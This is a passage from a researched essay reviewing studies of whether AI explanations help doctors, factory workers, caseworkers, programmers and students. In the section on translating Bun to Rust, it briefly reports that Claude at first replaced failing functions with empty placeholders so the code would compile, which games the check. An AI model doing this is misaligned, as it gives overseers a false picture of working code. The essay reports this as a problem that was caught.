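In a cleaner comparison published in 2024, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The small gain from adding the heatmap could easily be due to chance, and the AI alone scored 88.0%. Jin and colleagues had picked the heatmap method from 16 candidates because it best matched what the model was doing, so poor faithfulness probably doesn't explain the result. The maps showed where the model had found something but not what it had found, which didn't help the neurosurgeons recognise a wrong answer. Colin and colleagues had suspected the same weakness when heatmaps didn't help people with the foxes.

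An explanation in a doctor's own terms might do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues trained a model on features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Its explanations listed the features it had found and marked them on the image. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images with only the model's answer, and later judged the same images with the explanation as well. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

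Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember medical images poorly. They also found no significant difference between the two rounds in the cases where the AI was wrong, but this comparison is from their eye-movement analysis and may not be about accuracy.

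When dermatologists saw explanations, their eyes stopped about 23 times per image when they disagreed with the AI and 17 times when they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. If agreement makes doctors look less carefully, they will struggle to catch mistakes they share with the AI, as people did in the face-matching experiments.

The type of mark can also matter. In 2022, 220 American physicians read eight chest x-rays each, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six x-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the x-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw a typical x-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

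When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical x-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. With advice that was right three times out of four, they did better overall (about 75% correct against 70%), but perhaps only because the boxes were more persuasive. Since every physician saw one of the two explanations, the experiment can't show whether either was better than none. It also can't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because no one gave a diagnosis without advice.

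This result is somewhat at odds with a wider review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which covered 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Several studies linked similar cases and medical concepts to better decisions. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as "methodologically fragile", however, and a handful of favourable studies is not enough to rank the types of explanation.

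### Reasons in words

Written reasons are easier to follow than a heatmap, which could make them more useful or more misleading. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested written reasons on 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the AI, which was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

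| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made people more likely to follow the AI's answer, and written reasons had the largest effect. Written reasons look best for overall scores only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing the answer alone, they raised scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, the reasons would lower overall scores once its accuracy fell below about 58%. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers: "We were just able to train very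 good AI models for this setting." People with the AI still averaged only 75.8%, below the 83.3% that the AI would have scored alone.

GPT-4V, a language model, wrote the reasons to fit a diagnosis made by a different model. When that diagnosis was a false alarm, GPT-4V described a harmless mole as having signs of melanoma, such as one half not matching the other. It rarely invented a feature outright, and more often relied on vague criteria that the mole only partly met and that a layperson would struggle to dispute.

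In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest x-rays with help from an AI that gave different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis. One group had no AI help. The others saw either a short answer from GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses with a justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

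| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did clearly better than those without AI, and they scored 7.2 points higher than the group shown short answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes.

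That is true compared with the list, but not compared with the short answer. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses (30%) as those who read the short answer, but they accepted more right ones. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which would be surprising if they were checking the reasoning carefully.

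Some of the gain must also have come from better advice. GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. The extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage held after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in a stricter comparison limited to cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. Their objection is reasonable, but in those cases the format also changed the advice. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

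The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that reasons covering every option had worked well in Cohen's LSAT experiment and that doctors are used to weighing a list of possible diseases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists take five named diagnoses for a complete set and stop thinking of others. The options in an LSAT question are a complete set, which may explain the difference.

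### Does medical experience protect people?

In their other experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. An AI that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise.

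But the doctors were wrong nearly nine times in ten, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because the students did the same task and followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

The doctors' resistance also led them to miss correct diagnoses. Their first choice was right only about a third of the time, although the AI was right far more often. The share who had the correct disease among their three choices rose from 16% to about 60%, so many seem to have added the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

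The doctors did no better when the AI gave written reasons with its answer than when it gave the answer alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with reasons and by 25.8 without them, though this difference could be due to chance. Written reasons did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with reasons, compared with 0.08 when the doctors worked without AI.

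Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that experience gives radiologists limited protection against wrong AI advice. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

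Pesapane and colleagues, who tested heatmaps on mammograms, suggest that similar behaviour may have contributed to the failure of earlier computer-aided detection in mammography. They think radiologists may have relied too much on the program's marks or begun to doubt correct readings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

Explanations may help doctors more when they know less about the task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians who weren't radiologists gained considerably from correct advice with an explanation, and radiologists gained less. This is encouraging only when the advice is correct, because less experienced readers followed the wrong ratings most often in the mammography experiment.

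Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, though they might have done worse without the training.

### Can an explanation expose a biased model?

People often argue that heatmaps let doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who read about patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and 4.4 with one.

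The researchers also built models with crude biases, such as one that diagnosed heart failure in anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the x-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

Heatmaps helped people discover the husky model's shortcut, but their only task was to work out the model's rule. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a patient to diagnose and saw only a few answers from the biased model. They might have taken a heatmap over the wrong area as a crude picture, or as a sign of something they had missed. An engineer who reviewed hundreds of heatmaps before the hospital bought the model would have a better chance of noticing the bias.

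### Combining diagnoses without explanations

A doctor can ask a language model, unlike a heatmap, to justify its answers. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, however, access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' diagnoses. Physicians with access scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Zöller and colleagues showed in 2025 that physicians and models can diagnose cases well together without interacting. They took more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had made for 2,133 written cases, and had five language models diagnose the same cases. A program then merged the lists of likely diseases. Suppose a physician ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a model ranks the clot first and heart failure second. The merged list would put the clot first because it has the most support across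 the two lists.

Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians or models, and more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. The method involved no explanations. It worked because physicians and models tended to make different kinds of mistakes, as people and image-recognition networks did in the work of Steyvers and colleagues.

It also spares clinicians from combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, which they do badly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and overlooked how much of its evidence they already had. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to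 a radiologist with the AI's help.

Neither approach is ready to replace a consultation. The cases in Zöller's study were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. Groups of physicians also take up more physician time. And the models dated from 2024 or earlier, so adding physicians' diagnoses to those of newer models may help less.

### Outside the laboratory

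Most of these experiments asked doctors to judge cases on a screen, with nobody's health at stake. In several, the researchers invented the advice or chose how often it would be wrong. This let them study errors that would otherwise be rare, but it also affects the results. A doctor who sees an AI fail on one case in five may become more suspicious than one who sees it fail once a month. Chanda's dermatologists also saw as many melanomas as harmless moles, whereas most moles in a clinic are harmless.

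Participants in these studies often see very few wrong AI answers. Each of the 220 physicians saw two, as did each of Xu's lay participants. Having hundreds of participants can't fully make up for this, because the result may depend on which few cases the AI got wrong. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* also describes research in which AI made some radiologists better and others worse, so an explanation with no average effect may still affect particular doctors.

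Results from routine care vary with the task. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports that AI did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or speed up their reports in a study of 9,954 head scans at one hospital. But Sánchez reports clear gains from randomised trials in two kinds of screening. In a Swedish breast-screening programme with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of those examined with AI, compared with 40.4% of those examined without it.

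The colonoscopy system fits Fok and Weld's account well. It flags a suspicious spot during the examination, and the doctor can look at it straight away. The flag doesn't explain why the system reacted, but it makes the answer easy to check. But it can't help with growths the system misses, and doctors may become worse at finding those. In one before-and-after study in Sánchez's review, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had used such a system routinely.

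All of these studies in routine care compared AI with no AI, so they can't show whether giving reasons along with the AI's answers would have helped. A hospital that already uses a tool with heatmaps could test this by hiding the heatmaps for a random half of its cases.

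## What happens in other professions?

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested what heatmaps add to an AI's answer, once with factory workers and once with radiologists. All participants saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

### Circuit boards and chest x-rays

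At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of how often people caught a defect or lesion and how often they correctly passed an image without one.

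| | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| AI alone, circuit boards | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% |
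| AI alone, x-rays | 82.2% | 71.4% | – | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). These gains are roughly 1 standard deviation in the factory and 0.5 among radiologists, far larger than the average effect of 0.09 that Haag found for adding explanations to AI advice.

Only the factory workers got better at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They found no more lesions than those without heatmaps, and did better only because they raised false alarms on about 23% of the healthy x-rays instead of 32%.

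*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites the study as evidence that heatmaps make clinicians more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled wrong predictions less often with heatmaps than without them. The difference among radiologists may be due to chance, since the AI's accuracy figures imply it was wrong on only five of the 50 x-rays.

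The AI also seems to have been wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps therefore gained, on average, about half a right answer each from rejecting bad predictions and about ten from accepting good ones. The researchers hadn't told the workers how accurate the AI was. Workers who knew it was right on 195 of the 200 boards might have overruled it less often even without heatmaps.

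With heatmaps, both groups slightly outscored the AI on balanced accuracy. The radiologists found far more of the lesions than the AI did, but they judged about 79% of all the x-rays correctly, compared with the AI's 90%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. Neither experiment can establish synergy, because nobody worked without the AI.

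The factory workers may have rejected more wrong advice because they could check it. Senoner and colleagues gave all of them a picture of a circuit board without defects, so workers with a heatmap could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot in the picture. The radiologists had no such picture, and a shadow on a lung can be ambiguous even to someone looking straight at it. Senoner and colleagues instead explain that experts compare the heatmap with their professional knowledge. That explanation fits less well with a further experiment, in which online workers without this expertise inspected the circuit boards and gained almost as much from heatmaps (6.3 points).

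### Faulty risk scores in child welfare

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. The county later found that a software fault had distorted some scores, for example by entering zeros for parts of a family's history.

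*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. Among the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers seem to have picked out families in greater need.

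Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. The county required a supervisor's approval to leave a call labeled highest-risk uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

The workers saw only a number, without the reasons or inputs behind it, so they couldn't tell from it why a family had scored high or which scores were faulty. But they had heard the call, they could open the family's records, which were correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They may not even have noticed the errors. Someone who judged each call from the records, as before, would disagree with faulty scores more often than with sound ones anyway. The workers would probably have had more trouble catching mistakes if the model had used the correct records but scored them wrongly.

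The result may make the workers' decisions look somewhat better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores later, from records that could have changed since the call. An investigation might have added to a family's file and so raised the recalculated score. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault. They don't know whether giving workers reasons for the scores would have helped. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

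A score doesn't always reflect what caseworkers know, even when they fill in the form themselves. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined a risk assessment adopted by over 30 American states and found that its scores often didn't match what the same caseworkers had written about the family's risk. The mismatch doesn't show whether the scores or the written accounts were more accurate.

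People can override a mistaken recommendation without recognising the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. They may simply have preferred the lighter sentence.

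The studies of judges and hotline workers don't show what reasons would have added to the advice. Reasons didn't make forecasts more accurate in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, but the participants had only facts that the AI had also seen, whereas a hotline worker has also heard the caller.

### Accepting code before understanding it

Programmers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on their own. In August and September, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use these agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Just over half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, though 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of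 the responses, mostly because people answered too quickly, so the sample is far from random.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls it "comprehension debt" when a team accepts working code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. One practitioner said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Some practitioners also hand the repairs back to an agent and rely on tests to check them.

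Code reviewers say they would like explanations for the changes they review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them to rate how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated tests. For changes meant to tidy code without affecting what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing.

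All of this evidence comes from developers' own accounts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what 802 developers at one company did. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. The company reached that goal about ten months later, when AI was writing most of the changes. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, automated reviews outnumbered human ones, and people were increasingly approving changes without a comment.

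A reviewer who approves code without comment may still understand it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent completed more of the game but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without an agent, the students who had used one did only slightly better than the chatbot group, although they started with a more complete program. Professionals might do better, but they also have more code to keep track of.

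### Does poorly understood code break more often?

At the company He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo or repair changes more often as human review declined. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted changes written by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than changes written by people. It also found that when a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file had come from an AI less often than expected by chance. But this measure counts only repairs made by people, so it would miss bugs that developers ask an agent to repair in agent-written code, as some developers report doing.

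Security flaws can stay hidden because a program may work normally until somebody attacks it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. In 41% of them, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line in this code as in code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in code that a person and an agent wrote together. Writing some of the code themselves may therefore help developers avoid security flaws. But people may also leave all the coding to the agent in projects where security matters less to them, and scanners sometimes raise false alarms.

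In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, found no such problem. In late 2024, 151 participants, nearly all professionals, worked on a web application. Some added a feature with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the result without AI. The second group took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the code they received had been written with AI. But they were new to the code either way, so the experiment couldn't show whether developers who use AI understand their own code less. It also took place before coding agents were common.

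### Checking a million lines

When there is too much code to read, developers need another way to check it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But the programmer Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version is already in use.

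Sumner relied mainly on existing tests. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the code but none of the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old and checked whether the reviewers were catching mistakes. He accepted the new version, which added over a million lines, once every test passed.

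He still had to watch *how* the code was passing. When he wanted it to compile, meaning the computer could turn it into a working program, Claude at first replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from the released program, so the step was missing there even though the developers' own test version worked. Sumner published the count before the new version's official release, so users may find more.

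A translated program is easier to check than most other code because the old program already defines the right behaviour. For a new feature, somebody has to know what it should do. The most common reason developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

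### Why the jobs differ

| Job | Does the worker know something the system doesn't? | Do errors show quickly? | Can the worker test the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting circuit boards | Little | Not in the experiment | Yes, against a faultless board |
| Reading chest x-rays | Little, in the experiment | Not in the experiment | Not from the x-ray alone |
| Screening hotline calls | Yes, the call and the correct records | Slowly, and perhaps never if nobody investigates | Partly, by sending someone to visit |
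| Reviewing new code | Often, what the program is for | Crashes do, but security flaws may not | Partly, by running tests |
| Translating Bun | Some, from having built the original | Mostly | Yes, with the old program's tests |

The hotline workers could correct faulty scores without any explanation because they had evidence of their own. The factory workers had little other evidence, but the heatmap showed them where to look, and they could check what they saw. The radiologists had no extra evidence and no easy way to check the AI's answer, and heatmaps made them more likely to accept it even when it was wrong. Explanations may therefore matter most to people who have no separate evidence but can test what the explanation points to. The jobs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that. The county could test part of it by showing a random half of its hotline workers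 the inputs behind each score, then checking whether they caught more errors or opened the records less often.

How long people can safely put off understanding a decision depends partly on how quickly errors show. A programmer who accepts puzzling code can often wait for it to fail and then undo the change. Undoing the change doesn't help if an agent has already deleted data or read a password, and such actions may leave no trace in the code. Yet 64% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

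## Do students need to understand what the machine did?

Schools set exercises so that students can later solve similar problems alone. A programmer who accepts puzzling code may still get a working program, but a student who copies a correct answer gets nothing useful, because the teacher already knew the answer. How well a student and an AI perform together is therefore a poor measure of success in education, since a student who copies from an accurate AI will do very well on exercises but not on an exam taken alone.

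*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises people's scores while they use it, but their later unaided ability stays the same or falls. Results vary a good deal with how the interaction is designed, though, and the paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Maths practice with a chatbot

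*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others could also use a plain GPT-4 chatbot instructed to help with the problem at hand. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, a version given the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

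*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives one of the exercises, which was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, the plain chatbot would typically give a full solution, ending in 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. GPT Tutor would ask what the student had done so far, or what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

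The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences in earlier grades.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam scores, so its hints prevented the harm without measurably increasing what students learned.

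The plain chatbot could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes or by doing their work for them. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on students' results on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although the arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. The researchers conclude that students were mostly copying, and the chat records support this, since the most common request was simply for the answer.

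An explanation of the answer could hardly have helped students who weren't reading it. Even checking the answer would not have been enough. A student can confirm the equation of the line by seeing that x = −2 and y = 3 give zero and that the numbers in front of x and y haven't changed, but she may still not know how to find such an equation in the exam.

The experiment can't show which of GPT Tutor's features protected students, because the tutor both had the right solution and withheld it from them. The evidence on copying suggests that withholding the solution mattered more.

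### Tutors that improved learning

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, reports a randomised trial that compared an AI tutor with a physics class in which students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback. Students averaged 4.4 on a test after using the tutor and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

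The tutor used the same activities as the class. It had instructions to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer, and Kestin had given it the feedback notes he planned to use in class, KQED reports. So it eventually gave answers, unlike GPT Tutor. It also replaced the lesson, whereas the Turkish students all had a teacher's lesson first and used AI only to practise. The trial shows that a carefully prepared AI lesson can beat a good class, but it is weak evidence of how well a student would learn alone with an ordinary chatbot.

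An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That is about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later, the group was still 5.1 points ahead.

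Students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. About half of the students who used it asked mainly for explanations, and their gains on the test lasted. About a third used it mainly to draft text. Their essays were better at first, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the difference in results.

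The difference between the two tasks may explain why plain chatbots helped these undergraduates but harmed the Turkish students. A good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but learning to solve equations takes practice, which the chatbot let the students skip.

### What other trials found

A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met the review's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 used random assignment or a comparison group, but only 32 passed the screening. An AI model began the screening and researchers finished it.

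Of the 52 papers, 42 tested tools for students. Students more often learned something when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform used by 6,997 American pupils. The tutor gave hints and explanations, but the pupils practised more slowly and, overall, did no better on a later test. In a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, those whose teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those who had standard lessons.

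Two smaller experiments come closer to testing whether seeing the reasons helps. Blasco and Charisi found that high-school students did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. Cao and colleagues found that, among 199 American college students, those whose feedback immediately gave the answer with an explanation scored higher on a later test than those whose feedback started with encouragement and hints. So withholding the answer isn't always better, even though it seems to have protected the Turkish students.

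Walker and colleagues also describe a study of 3.2 million answers on an American maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on unsupervised problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot. On supervised tests, their odds of getting such problems right fell by about 25% compared with problems that used graphs. This fits the idea that copying replaced practice, but nobody recorded who used ChatGPT.

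Most of the studies were short. A few found that gains lasted up to a week, but none shows whether an AI tutor leaves students better at a subject years later.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Adults learning on the job can also hand over the part of the work that would have taught them something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone was told to finish as fast as possible, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

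The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15% (the paper reports 17%). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the programmers a good deal.

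Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
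| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored far higher than those who used it only to get the task done. But the groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so programmers who were more curious or more skilled to begin with may have asked more questions. Asking for an explanation can't be enough by itself, because 21 of the 25 programmers with recordings asked for one at least once, and the AI group as a whole still scored lower.

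The explanations associated with better scores were mostly about Trio and how to use it. They taught people about the problem. Hardly anyone needed to know why GPT-4o had written a particular line.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned $150 however much they learned, so they had less reason to study the code than an employee who would need Trio again. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They tended to improve less when the AI's help had replaced their own reasoning.

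*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so they may select people who practise with AI but still do the work themselves. Two programmers can therefore hand in equally good AI-assisted work and differ greatly in what they can do alone.

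### Errors that learners don't notice

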